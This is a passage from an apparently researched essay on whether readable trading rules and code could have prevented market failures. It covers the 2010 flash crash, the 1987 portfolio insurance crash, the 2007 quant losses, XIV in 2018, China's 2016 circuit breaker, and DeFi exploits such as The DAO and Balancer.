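The two groups of intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts net before or during the crash. The high-frequency traders' net position peaked at about 4,000. As the price fell, long-term sellers sold at least 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. To absorb all of these, the intermediaries would have had to hold several times their peak position. Arbitrageurs and other opportunistic traders bought most of them, at lower and lower prices.

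Kirilenko and colleagues then measured how the high-frequency traders' holdings changed each second with the price in that second and in the previous 20 seconds. They tested whether this relationship was different while the price was falling. Only one of the 21 price terms changed significantly, about what chance would produce. A joint test found no overall change for the high-frequency traders, but the market makers' pattern did change.

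The high-frequency traders could still do harm without changing their behaviour. They sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as they usually did when their holdings grew large, and the price fell further as they sold. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* adds that the firms generally used similar algorithms, so they all pushed the market in the same direction. The test also covers only 13 minutes of falling prices and pools 16 accounts, so the average could hide one firm's odd behaviour. The data include completed trades but not cancelled orders, so the high-frequency traders could have withdrawn many of their quotes without the data showing it.

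Even so, the finding implies that someone who fully understood the code of all 16 traders' programs on Wednesday would have been right about how each would respond on Thursday. They could still have failed to expect the crash, because they would not have known that a $4.1 billion order was about to arrive and be executed in 19 minutes. If the programs had behaved in some new way, the explanation would probably lie in a rarely used branch of their code, and an engineer might have found it in advance.

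A person with access to all of these programs could at least have added up their position limits and seen how little the programs could hold in total, but each firm kept its code private. A regulator could also have obtained nearly the same number without the code by using the previous days' trading records, as Kirilenko and colleagues later did.

### From the rule to the size of the fall

Even someone who also knew about the order would still have struggled to work out how far the price would drop. Kyle and Obizhaeva tried to do so after the event, using a formula that relates the size of an order to its effect on the price. The formula was based on about 400,000 orders in US shares, and they scaled it up to the market for index futures. It gives a fall of 0.61% for the 75,000 contracts, but the actual fall was 5.12%. An older rule of thumb, that selling 1% of a market's total value lowers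 the price by 1%, gives 0.03%.

Kyle and Obizhaeva suspect that speed accounts for the difference. The program sold about fifteen times as fast as traders had sold similar orders before. If the temporary effect on the price grows in proportion to speed, the prediction rises to about 9%. Even with the size of the order and a formula that economists published years later, a reader of the rule could therefore have defended any forecast between 0.03% and 9%.

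Aldrich and colleagues built a small artificial market from rules short enough to read in a minute. Two high-frequency programs follow the same rule. If the price has dropped by at least two ticks (a tick is the smallest price step) over the last two periods, they sell to every buyer at the best bid and then offer to buy one tick lower. If it has risen by two ticks, they do the reverse. A third program stands in for the rest of the market and trades at random. Each run lasts the equivalent of about 17 minutes and counts as a crash if the price rises or falls 5% within a minute.

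When the random trader acted in 80% of the periods, none of the 100 runs crashed. At 70%, 11 out of 100 crashed, and at 50%, 53 did. Aldrich and colleagues then tilted the random trader towards selling by 9%, to imitate the mutual fund, and the number of crashes rose to 2, 22 and 68.

Aldrich and colleagues chose the high-frequency rule because it produces hot potato trading, and they do not suggest that any real firm used it. The simulation therefore cannot show what happened on 6 May, but it does show that the same two readable programs can be almost harmless or very dangerous depending on who else is trading. They had to run the programs to get those percentages because no one could work them out by reading the rules.

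### Arguments over the cause

Eric Hunsader, the founder of the market-data firm Nanex, disputed the official description of the selling program almost immediately. Flood reported in *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade* in October 2010 that the program belonged to the fund's broker, Barclays Capital, not to Waddell & Reed. Hunsader, who had received data on the trade, called the program "a very good algorithm" that did take price into account. He thought the real damage came from firms that resold the contracts very quickly. The CFTC replied that it had interviewed the trader and the broker about the algorithm and was confident in its description, but it would not say whether it had spoken to the engineers at Barclays.

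That month, The TRADE's *Mixed signals on 6 May* reported Hunsader's claim that Waddell & Reed was flying in the program's developer to settle the matter. It also raised the questions of whether a trader had overridden a price setting and why nobody had intervened once the effect was visible. Staff at both the fund and its broker would normally have been watching.

Five months after the crash, well-informed people still disagreed about whether a one-sentence rule included price. Anyone with the source file and the day's settings could probably have settled this in an afternoon, but only a few engineers could read the file. Both sides may have been partly right. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study of the seller's own trading records, which found that half of the child orders were limit orders and half were market orders. The program may therefore have used prices to place each child order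 while its overall pace depended only on volume.

In *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen, who also wrote that study, emphasise a breakdown of arbitrage. Ordinarily a large seller of E-minis can reach buyers in other markets, because arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell SPY or shares to those buyers. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller can sell only to buyers in the E-mini market. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) describes how the prices of the same asset on different exchanges drifted apart seconds before the plunge, both for the index products and for the 31 shares that crashed hardest.

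By following its instructions, the program cost the seller a lot of money. At the widest gap, buyers could get the E-mini for over 1% less than other traders were bidding for SPY. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen estimates the seller's excess cost at between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2% to 6% of the whole order.

Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive" and estimate that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY failed at about 2:44:27. The E-mini had been falling steeply since about 2:42, so the failure may have deepened the last part of the fall but cannot have started it. It is also unclear why arbitrage failed. Aldrich and colleagues suspect that, at least after the pause, the arbitrageurs had reached position limits set by their firms' brokers. If so, the limits were a precaution of the kind that Min and Borch warn about.

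In 2015 US authorities alleged that spoofing had also contributed materially to the crash. Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, so as to mislead other traders about supply and demand. The authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, of using a program to keep large sell orders in the book a few steps above the current price. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but the plea did not settle what caused the crash.

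Aldrich and colleagues think that Sarao probably did not cause the crash. Sarao's program typically added 2,400 contracts to the order book, 600 at each of four prices. Using order-book data from 34 days, they estimated that an addition of that size moves the price by at most about 0.0001% over the next five seconds, while the E-mini fell about 5%. The book had also been similarly lopsided on several days in late April and early May, and no crash followed. Terrence Hendershott, an expert for the government, had found that such imbalances do affect prices. Aldrich and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out a chain reaction, because some firms' programs might have been monitoring the part of the book where Sarao's orders were.

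They could not check, because they had no access to those programs. Readable code might have helped more here than anywhere else in the case. With every firm's program and settings, a regulator could have simulated the afternoon without the mutual fund's order, then without Sarao's orders, then without the pause, and compared the results. The regulator would have had to guess how the human traders would behave, and the number of programs would have made this a huge project, but the results would have been much better evidence than a correlation.

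### Treasury bonds in 2014 and sterling in 2016

The same difficulty arose on 15 October 2014 in the market for US government bonds, one of the most liquid in the world. Between 9:33 and 9:45 in the morning, the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded, with no news to explain it. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC published a joint staff report in July 2015. The staff had detailed trading records and sorted the accounts by type of organisation, such as banks and specialist trading firms. This let them establish who had traded and when liquidity had fallen, but they found no single cause.

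Better records of the same kind might not have helped, because they show only what each account did at the prices that occurred. To say what caused a crash, an investigator also needs to know what the accounts would have done at other prices. For automated traders, that information is in the programs.

Investigators had less data after 7 October 2016, when the pound fell about 9% against the dollar in early Asian trading and soon regained much of the loss. Currencies have no central exchange, so nobody holds a complete record of who traded. A committee of central bankers at the BIS examined the event and again found no single cause, pointing to a quiet hour, heavy selling and stop-loss orders triggered by the falling price. It also thought that the CME's automatic pause in sterling futures might have worsened the fall, because some firms' programs relied on futures prices and withdrew from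 the currency market when those prices stopped.

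## Trading rules that were published in advance and failed anyway

Most of the programs that traded during the 2010 flash crash were private, but outsiders could read some other trading rules well before they failed. Academic journals had described the selling rule that contributed to the crash of October 1987, and a strategy much like the ones that lost heavily in August 2007 had been in print for seventeen years. A volatility note that collapsed in February 2018 followed a formula that anyone could work out on paper. China's exchanges announced the circuit breaker of January 2016 a month before it shut their markets twice in four days.

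### Portfolio insurance, October 1987

A pension fund that owns shares can limit its losses by buying a put option, a contract that gives the holder the right to sell at a fixed price. In the 1980s funds often could not find a put with the price and expiry date they wanted, so specialist firms offered a substitute called portfolio insurance. The fund holds both shares and cash, and a formula from option theory sets the proportion of each for every level of the market. The fund sells shares when prices fall and buys them when prices rise. If it trades in time, it ends up with roughly as much money as it would have had with a real put.

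In *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility*, Grossman (1987) gave the example of an investor who has $1,000 and wants at least $900 after two periods. A share costs $10 and moves up or down by 10% in each period. A common version of the rule starts with about 69 shares and $310 in cash. If the price falls to $9, the investor sells half the shares, leaving about 34.5 shares and $621 in cash. If the price falls again, to $8.10, the shares and cash together are worth $900.

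This works only if somebody buys the 34.5 shares at $9. A single small fund can assume somebody will, but the formula has no term for the number of people using it. If the funds using the rule own 2% of all shares, everyone else has to buy 1% of all shares after the first fall. If they own 40%, everyone else has to buy 20%, and the price will not stay at $9.

The main account of the crash is the Brady report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988), which found that a typical insurance model called for selling more than 20% of a portfolio when the market fell 10%. Computers calculated the trades, and most insurers sold index futures, which were quicker and cheaper to trade than shares. As in 2010, arbitrageurs carried the selling over to the New York Stock Exchange.

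Between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October, bad trade figures and a proposed tax on takeovers helped push the market down by about 10%. Insurers were managing between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares. Even at the lower figure, their formulas required them to sell $12 billion by Friday evening, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

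On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow fell 22.6%. Portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, more than 40% of the futures trading by anyone other than market makers. Three of them also sold nearly $2 billion of the record $21 billion of shares traded on the exchange that day. The task force noted that these sales were a small fraction of what the formulas required.

Hedge funds, investment banks and other active traders understood how portfolio insurance worked and could see that the insurers were behind on the selling it required. They sold first, hoping to buy back more cheaply after the insurers had sold. They knew from the published rule that the insurers would have to sell, and by acting on that knowledge they added to the fall.

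Two months before the crash, Grossman, an economist then at Princeton, had explained that people could not learn from the rule what they would learn from the price of a real put. That price rises with the number of investors who want protection. When it is high, buyers can see that protection is expensive, and other traders can see that they could make money by keeping cash ready to buy in a fall. Home-made puts have no market price, so neither group gets this information.

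Suppose that half the time nobody uses portfolio insurance, and the other half most investors do. Traders who might buy when prices fall must decide beforehand how much cash to keep available. They cannot tell which situation they are in, so they keep an average amount, which is more than they need when nobody is insured and far too little when most investors are. Grossman concluded that prices would swing more than if everyone knew how many investors were using the strategy, and that the insured funds would not know how much their protection would cost.

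He wrote that the problem "may not now exist, and may never exist", so he was not predicting a crash. He thought traders could estimate the number of users from the size of price swings, provided that the number changed slowly. It changed quickly in 1987, when the amount under portfolio insurance more than quadrupled. That amount was also hard to measure. In its report, the Brady task force could only put it between $60 billion and $90 billion, even though it had the exchanges' transaction records and had spoken to hundreds of market participants.

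It is less certain how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash. In testimony kept by the SEC Historical Society, the SEC's staff concluded that no single factor was responsible. London had fallen 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened, though some American mutual funds were among the sellers there. The insured portfolios also held at most about 3% of American shares. But a small group of owners can overwhelm a market if they all have to sell on the same day, and the backlog on Friday evening was large relative to a day's trading.

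### A strategy from the journals, August 2007

Nearly twenty years later, several hedge funds that traded shares by formula suffered, in three days, the worst losses in their history. The press reported that they had lost between 5% and 30% so far that month. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Daily returns evidently did not follow the usual bell curve, under which nobody should expect even one such day in the lifetime of the universe.

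The funds kept their code and holdings private. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, therefore used a stand-in, a contrarian rule that academics had published in 1990. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. (Selling short means selling borrowed shares in order to buy them back later.) With *N* shares to choose from, the size of each position is

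position = −(1/*N*) × (the share's return yesterday − the average return yesterday)

If the average share rose 1% yesterday, the rule sells short three times as much, by value, of a share that rose 4% as it buys of a share whose price didn't change. Total purchases and short sales are equal in value, so a general rise or fall in the market should matter very little. The rule makes money when yesterday's unusual moves partly reverse.

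Khandani and Lo ran the rule on several thousand American shares from 1995 to August 2007, ignoring trading costs. In 2006 its daily return had a standard deviation of 0.52%. It lost 1.16% on Tuesday 7 August 2007, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday. On Friday it gained 5.92%, which left it down 0.43% for the week. Broad market indices did not move unusually on the Tuesday or the Wednesday.

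Khandani and Lo think this pattern arose because at least one large fund with similar holdings had to liquidate them quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages. Such a fund sells the shares it owns, which have mostly done badly, and buys back the shares it had sold short, which have mostly done well. This pushes the losers down and the winners up, so every fund with similar positions loses on both sides. Some of these funds then reduce their own positions to limit their losses, which moves prices further in the same direction. Prices return once the liquidation stops, but a fund that reduced its positions on Thursday misses much of Friday's recovery.

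They ran the same rule on data from August and September 1998, when Russia's default led to the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, and the rule showed no sign of trouble. Its text had not changed by 2007, but funds were trading much more money on similar strategies, a good deal of it borrowed.

A careful outsider might have noticed that the rule's average daily return, before costs, fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, as one would expect if more people were using similar strategies. But the decline could also have had other causes, such as calmer markets and better trading technology. Nor could an outsider tell from it how much the funds had borrowed, although many had probably borrowed more to make up for the lower returns. Khandani and Lo say the losses were probably so large partly because people generally didn't realize how crowded these strategies had become.

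Khandani and Lo acknowledge that this evidence is indirect. They saw no fund's actual trades and described their paper as an evolving case study. The link between the simple public rule and the private ones depends on both having done badly on the same three days. In a follow-up under the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) found signs that the trouble began in July and lasted until the end of the year, and that traders who normally act as market makers began to withdraw on 8 August. These findings support the idea of a forced sale but still do not identify the seller.

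### XIV and its daily trade, February 2018

The number of users was much better known in the case of XIV, a note that the Swiss bank Credit Suisse sold to investors who wanted to bet on calm markets. Traders measure expected turbulence with the VIX, an index calculated from the prices of options on American shares, and they can buy and sell futures on it. Each day, XIV moved by about the same percentage as an index of these futures, but in the opposite direction, so if the index fell 1%, the note gained about 1%.

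A product like this must trade every day. Let *A* be its assets in the morning, *L* its stated multiple of the index's daily return, and *r* the index's return that day. For XIV, *L* is −1.

1. In the morning the issuer holds futures worth *L* × *A*. A negative number means that it has sold futures short.
2. By the close this position is worth *L* × *A* × (1 + *r*), and the assets have become *A* × (1 + *L* × *r*).
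3. To deliver the promised multiple tomorrow, the issuer needs a position of *L* × *A* × (1 + *L* × *r*).

The issuer has to trade the difference between the position it needs and the one it has:

trade = *L* × *A* × (1 + *L* × *r*) − *L* × *A* × (1 + *r*) = *L*(*L* − 1) × *A* × *r*

If an inverse note has $1 billion of assets and the index rises 50% in a day, the issuer's short position grows from $1 billion to $1.5 billion, while the note's assets shrink to $500 million. The short position for the next day should be only $500 million, so the issuer must buy back $1 billion of futures. The formula gives the same amount: (−1) × (−2) × $1 billion × 0.5 = $1 billion.

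*L*(*L* − 1) is also positive for products that multiply the index's gains, so their issuers have to buy on the same days.

| Promised multiple, *L* | *L*(*L* − 1) | Trade after a 50% rise, per $1 billion of assets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 2 | buy $1 billion |
| 3 | 6 | buy $3 billion |
| −1 | 2 | buy $1 billion |

Products for investors who bet on turbulence and products for investors who bet on calm all need to buy when the index rises, so their purchases add up instead of balancing each other.

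The purchases also raise the index, much as the selling program of 2010 added to the volume that set its own pace. Suppose that the index rises 30% for other reasons, and that each $1 billion of purchases adds another *k*. With $1 billion in the inverse note, the total rise is

*r* = 0.30 + *k* × 2 × *r*, or *r* = 0.30 / (1 − 2*k*)

If *k* is 20%, the index ends the day up 50%. If *k* is 35%, it ends the day up 100% and the note is worthless. These values are invented. The real one isn't in any prospectus, because it depends on how many people are willing to sell VIX futures late in the afternoon on a bad day.

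On Monday 5 February 2018 the S&P 500 fell about 4% and the VIX rose 20 points, its largest one-day increase since the 1987 crash. BIS's *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018) attributes much of that jump to the daily trades of these products, which together had about $4 billion of assets at the end of 2017. Maizels (2018) pointed out in a Bank of England staff blog post, *Is the tail wagging the dog?*, that volatility measures for currencies and interest rates moved much less. A general panic would probably have raised those measures sharply too.

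Other traders knew that the issuers would have to buy shortly before 4:15 p.m., when the products' daily values are published. The price of VIX futures began to climb at about 3:30, apparently because these traders were buying first. Traders exchanged 115,862 contracts in one minute at 4:08, roughly a quarter of the market. According to BIS's figures, XIV lost 84% of its value. XIV's terms allowed Credit Suisse to end the notes after a loss of 80% or more, and it did.

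Credit Suisse may have foreseen this as well. According to Midpage's *Set Capital LLC v. Credit Suisse* (2021), a summary of an investors' lawsuit, the bank's purchases had already amplified jumps in the index in 2011, 2015 and 2016. A week before the collapse, it offered another 16.275 million notes for sale. According to Cohen Milstein, the investors' law firm, the bank warned in the offering documents that its trading "could affect" the index but added that it had no reason to expect a material effect. The investors say that they lost $1.8 billion and that the bank made at least $475 million. The Second Circuit (2021), a federal appeals court, found most of the claims plausible and let them go ahead, but did not decide whether they were true.

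Many of the investors had less excuse than the holders of contrarian portfolios in 2007, since they could have looked up both the formula and the assets. The issuers marketed such products for short-term use, but many buyers kept them as a long-term bet that markets would stay calm, which was profitable for years.

### The index's undisclosed "auto hold"

Investors could not look up one of the rules that affected XIV that afternoon. S&P Dow Jones Indices published the underlying index, which it calculated from the live prices of VIX futures. But its software had a feature called Auto Hold, meant to catch bad data. When the index moved too far, the software kept publishing the old value until an employee confirmed the new one or the index returned to its normal range.

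On 5 February the index froze at intervals between 4:00 and 5:08 p.m. XIV's official intraday value came from the index, so it froze too, even while the note's market price was moving. Credit Suisse's right to end the notes depended on this official value, and investors watching it could not see how close they were to losing nearly everything. Credit Suisse did not know about Auto Hold either until after the market closed, when it asked why the value had stopped moving.

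The SEC (2021) charged S&P Dow Jones Indices with failing to disclose Auto Hold, and the company paid $9 million. It neither admitted nor denied the findings (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 2021). SEC commissioner Hester Peirce (2021) opposed the case. She agreed that the company should have told Credit Suisse about Auto Hold, but argued that the company had not sold any security and that Credit Suisse was responsible for informing investors. She also described Auto Hold as a common feature of indices, which suggests that readers of other published index rules may be unaware of a similar exception.

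At Knight Capital, the engineers had the source code but were wrong about which version one server was running. Here outsiders had an accurate description of how the index normally worked, but it omitted Auto Hold, the branch that mattered on the most extreme day in the index's history. They could not have found it by reading the description carefully, though an employee of the index company with access to the software presumably could have found it easily. Auto Hold deprived investors of an accurate value during the hour when they most needed one, but the purchases of futures would have caused the collapse without it.

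### China's circuit breaker, January 2016

The press explained China's circuit breaker in early December 2015, according to the Chennai Centre for China Studies, and no one has reported a secret exception to it. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5% in either direction, trading would stop for 15 minutes. If it moved 7%, trading would stop for the rest of the day. The American circuit breaker first stopped trading after a 7% fall, and then for only 15 minutes.

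The rule took effect on Monday 4 January 2016. Shares began falling as soon as the market opened, and the first halt came at about 1:13 p.m., according to CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016). When trading resumed, the index's fall soon reached 7% and the market closed for the day. On Thursday the same thing happened within 29 minutes of the market opening. The authorities then suspended the circuit breaker, which had been in force for four days.

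A known threshold can attract prices, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose the market is down 4% and an investor needs to sell that day. If prices fall another point, trading stops for 15 minutes, and a further two-point fall after that closes the market for the day. Selling now is safer than risking being unable to sell later. Each early sale pushes the index closer to the threshold, which gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell. *Circuit breakers*, published by CISI, a professional body for people who work in finance, describes this incentive as one of the problems with the Chinese rule.

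The effect exists only because investors know where the threshold is. If the theory is right, publishing the threshold helped cause this failure, whereas in the other cases publication gave people too little information to prevent those failures.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled the magnet effect mathematically in a market where investors anticipate the halt when deciding how much to trade. In the model, prices swing much more widely as they approach the threshold, which makes the halt more likely. Trading increases sharply, and large falls become more likely relative to large rises. Their empirical analysis supported these predictions. They also found that a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, so the magnet effect alone does not justify abolishing it.

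The evidence from China is mixed. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts on 4 and 7 January delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility. But *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?*, a study of intraday prices, found no magnet effect between the 5% and 7% thresholds, where critics had expected it to be strongest. It also rejected the complaint that the thresholds were too easy to reach.

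Investors had another reason to sell that week. After the crash of the previous summer, the government had banned anyone who owned more than 5% of a company from selling, and the ban was due to expire on Friday 8 January. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) mentions analysts' predictions that these owners might then sell more than 1 trillion yuan of shares. Anyone who believed this had reason to sell before Friday, with or without a circuit breaker. The magnet effect is a plausible part of the explanation, but with only two days of halts to study, it is very hard to separate the two motives and determine how large a part it played.

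GlobalCapital's *China can circuit-break its way back to order* reported that critics were already objecting to the proposal, chiefly because they disliked further state intervention, but predicted that the plan would work in China's favour in the long run. Both sides could read the complete rule, but they could not learn from it how many shareholders would want to sell at once.

### Publishing the totals

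In 1987 and 2007, the most damaging unknown was how much money followed the same rule. Grossman had proposed a way to reveal this without anyone publishing code. Investors could voluntarily give exchanges the orders they planned to execute if prices fell, and the exchanges would display the total at each price, without names. Portfolio insurers had little reason for secrecy, because they sold according to a formula and had no special knowledge of the companies. Kidder Peabody, a broker, already announced some of its portfolio-insurance clients' trades in advance, as far as exchange rules against prearranged trading allowed.

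XIV is a rough test of whether such totals are enough. On 5 February traders knew when the issuers would buy and could estimate how much. Grossman had hoped that a warning would bring in traders willing to take the other side. Apparently, the traders who acted on this one instead bought ahead of the issuers, just as active traders in 1987 had sold ahead of the insurers, and this made the issuers' final purchases larger and more expensive. A warning probably helps more when the market is large enough and others have time to raise money and compete for the business. In 2018 the issuers had to buy within minutes in a market that was small compared with their needs.

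Publication let some people predict the direction of the trades in 1987, and the direction, time and approximate size in 2018. No one could have used it to predict when the losses of August 2007 would begin, because they probably began with a fund that needed cash for reasons unrelated to its share-trading rule. Those who did predict a failure could usually earn more by trading on it than by warning anyone. People who find a fault in public blockchain code can sometimes profit more directly, by taking the money themselves.

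## Smart contracts: trading code that anyone can read, attackers included

A smart contract is a program that holds and moves assets by its own rules. It is stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers copy and update together. On Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for smart contracts, anyone can add a program or use an existing one. Programmers have used smart contracts to build exchanges, lenders and investment funds, known together as decentralised finance, or DeFi. DeFi held more than $253 billion at its peak in December 2021, according to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DeFi (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022).

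### An exchange with one formula

An automated exchange has no order book. Its contract holds a pool of two assets, and traders swap one for the other at a price that depends on how much of each is in the pool. Under the most common rule, a trade must leave the product of the two balances unchanged. If the pool holds *x* ether (Ethereum's currency) and *y* dollars, a trader who pays in *a* ether receives *b* dollars, where

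(*x* + *a*) × (*y* − *b*) = *x* × *y*, so *b* = *y* × *a* / (*x* + *a*)

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts*, give the example of a pool with 100 ether and $400,000, which makes one ether worth $4,000. (The dollars are really tokens backed by dollars.) Without fees, sellers would receive these amounts:

| Ether sold | Dollars received | Average price | Price afterwards |
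|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,960 | $3,960 | $3,921 |
| 10 | $36,364 | $3,636 | $3,306 |
| 100 | $200,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

A large sale gets a bad price, as it would in a thin order book. Arbitrageurs then buy the cheap ether from the pool, which brings the price back towards $4,000.

Unlike the reader of an ordinary execution algorithm, someone who reads this contract and looks up its balances can work out to the cent what a sale will bring in, if nobody else trades first.

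The effects on other contracts that rely on the pool are harder to foresee. Suppose a lending contract accepts ether as security for loans and values it at the pool's current price. A very large trade can briefly push that price far from the real one, causing the lender to value its loans wrongly. Deus Finance, a lender, lost $3.1 million through a fault of this type, although its code had passed at least one audit and the exchange had no fault. Zhou and colleagues found such price manipulation in 28 of the 181 incidents they studied. A lender can protect itself by using an average price over a longer period.

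### Everyone has the running code

Knight's engineers were wrong about which version one of their servers was running, and investors in XIV had never heard of Auto Hold. Neither mistake should be possible with a smart contract whose developers have published the source. Anyone can translate the source into machine instructions and check that they match those on the blockchain. The contract's balances and settings are public too.

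Readers can also copy the current state of the blockchain to their own computer and test a transaction there before sending it. In 2010 a regulator would have needed the private programs of hundreds of firms to rehearse the flash crash this way.

Smart contracts are therefore the strongest available test of what readable code can do, since the first step of oversight takes almost no effort and the public has the same access as the developers. But developers can publish only the machine instructions, which are much harder to follow. Zhou and colleagues also observe that many users go by a contract's marketing and don't inspect it before trusting it with money.

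Smart contracts are also a harsher test than the earlier cases in one respect. Nobody was trying to set off Power Peg, but attackers read smart contracts looking for faults and can keep what they take. A high failure rate among smart contracts would therefore not mean that reading code is equally poor at preventing accidents.

### The DAO, 2016

The DAO was an investment fund without managers. Investors bought tokens with ether and voted on which projects the contract should pay for. By late May 2016 it had raised 11.5 million ether, worth about $150 million, and controlled 16% of all ether in existence.

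On 27 May, researchers who had studied the contract's voting rules published *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO* (Hacking Distributed, 2016). The paper listed seven concerns about how the rules for voting and leaving the fund would lead investors to behave. For example, investors who had voted on a proposal could not leave the fund until the vote ended. An investor who thought a proposal was bad was therefore safer leaving at once than voting against it, so bad proposals would face too little opposition. The paper called for a halt to new investments until the rules were improved.

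They were right to worry about how investors would leave the fund, but their list did not include the fault that cost investors the money. It was in the function that let dissenting investors split off with their share. Programmers call this type of fault re-entrancy, meaning that a contract can be interrupted partway through a task, while its records are still out of date. As with Knight's counter, the problem was the order of the steps.

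Security researchers did find the fault in time, and disclosed it publicly on 9 June, according to lecture slides by Osterrieder (2025). But nobody could repair the contract, because the developers had deployed it in a form that no one could change. People proposed moving the money somewhere safe, but they did not agree on a plan quickly enough. On 17 June an attacker began to drain the fund, and took 3.6 million ether, about a third of the total.

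The contract's rules then prevented the attacker from withdrawing the ether for 27 days, according to an explanation from the time kept in the AI Incident Database. Ethereum's community used the delay to agree on a "hard fork", a change to the blockchain's code, which moved the stolen ether to an address from which investors could recover it. Investors who adopted the change could avoid any loss, according to LexBlog's summary of the SEC's findings.

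This remedy was possible partly because the theft was so large, and few thefts would persuade a whole community to rewrite its ledger. In Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026), someone who co-wrote the call for a moratorium recalls that the attacker's wallet held 5% of all ether and that another 10% was still at risk.

Reading the code therefore worked fairly well at The DAO. Oversight failed at the fourth step, which was to stop the program. The moratorium by itself would probably not have stopped the theft, since it would have blocked payments to new projects, while the thief used the function for leaving The DAO. But it might have given the developers time to replace the contract.

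### Balancer, 2025

Balancer is an automated exchange with more elaborate formulas than the one above. On 3 November 2025 attackers took more than $100 million from one type of pool in the exchange's second version, on nine blockchains. Estimates of the loss vary. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts it at over $125 million, including losses from projects that had copied Balancer's code. About $45 million of that was reportedly recovered.

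The fault was a rounding error. Smart contracts calculate in whole numbers of a tiny unit, so division often leaves a fraction that the program has to round up or down. One of Balancer's functions always rounded down, even where it should have rounded up. The resulting error is less than one unit, which is negligible if the correct figure is a billion units but can approach 10% if it is ten. A reader could not have told from that line of code alone how much the error mattered.

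Several professional teams had read Balancer's code. CryptoNewz's *How a Tiny Rounding Error Ignited Balancer's $128M Multi-Chain DeFi Exploit* mentions ten audits, and Secure Blink's *$128M Balancer Exploit Exposes DeFi Precision Flaw* mentions eleven. These totals make the failure look worse than it was, because the auditors had looked at different versions and parts of the code. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), engineers at the security firm OpenZeppelin, explain that their firm audited only versions from before the fault existed.

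Another auditor came much closer. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) is a fairly candid account of the firm's own reviews:

- In April 2021 the firm reviewed a version without the fault. It found similar rounding problems with a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs.
- In October 2021 it reviewed a different type of pool and noticed the problem that attackers would use four years later. It could not tell whether anyone could profit from it there, so it recorded the finding as "undetermined severity" and recommended more tests.
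- In September 2022 it reviewed the type of pool that attackers later emptied. The shared library of mathematical functions, where the problem was, was outside the scope of that review.

The developers had also noticed the rounding and, according to rekt.news' *Balancer*, wrote in a code comment that its effect was "expected to be minimal".

At Balancer, unlike at Knight, people clearly misjudged code they had read. The people who wrote the line understood what it did but underestimated the consequences, and specialists who saw the same problem could not determine them. According to Trail of Bits, most of the industry did not consider rounding a serious risk in 2021. Thieves began exploiting it later, after easier faults had become scarce.

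### Audited and unaudited contracts

Two famous failures are too few to show how often audits work. Zhou and colleagues roughly compared audited and unaudited projects in a sample of 776 DeFi projects on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, a rival blockchain. By the end of April 2022, attackers had hit 23 of the 563 audited projects (4.1%) and 33 of the 213 unaudited ones (15.5%).

The difference is large, but audits may not have caused all of it. Developers who pay for an audit are probably more careful in other ways. But audited projects may also hold more money and attract more thieves, which would make audits look less useful than they are. Zhou and colleagues took their list of audits from June 2022, so some projects may have commissioned an audit only after an attack. With just 56 attacked projects in the sample, they call the result a rough approximation.

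They also modelled how much harm attacks did to affected projects, and found no strong evidence that an earlier audit or the ability to pause reduced it. The two results are compatible, because an audit may make a successful attack less likely without making it less harmful.

In *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, Beyer (2026) examined 218 incidents between January 2022 and March 2026 that cost $7.76 billion. Of these, 105 (48%) hit projects that had published at least one audit. Beyer had no count of audited projects that escaped attack, so the percentage does not measure the risk to an audited project.

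In nine of the twelve largest cases at audited projects, the cause lay outside what a normal audit examines, such as the theft of a key that works like a password. In the other three, the code was at fault, but either the developers had changed it after the audit or the auditors had not fully examined that part. Beyer works for an audit firm and has an interest in this conclusion, though it fits what happened at Balancer. The problem also resembles Knight's mistake, because people rely on a review of one version of the code while another is running, even though everyone can see which version that is.

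### Faults that tools cannot recognise

Developers can also run automated tools over their code to look for faults. Zhang and colleagues collected 385 faults from 2021 and 2022 that an outsider could have used to take money. They found 341 in the records of Code4rena, a platform where developers offer prizes to anyone who finds faults in a contract before its launch. The other 44 came from contracts already in use. They then checked which faults fell within the scope of 37 published tools, generously assuming that each tool works perfectly within that scope. The tools covered 20.5% of the faults in each group.

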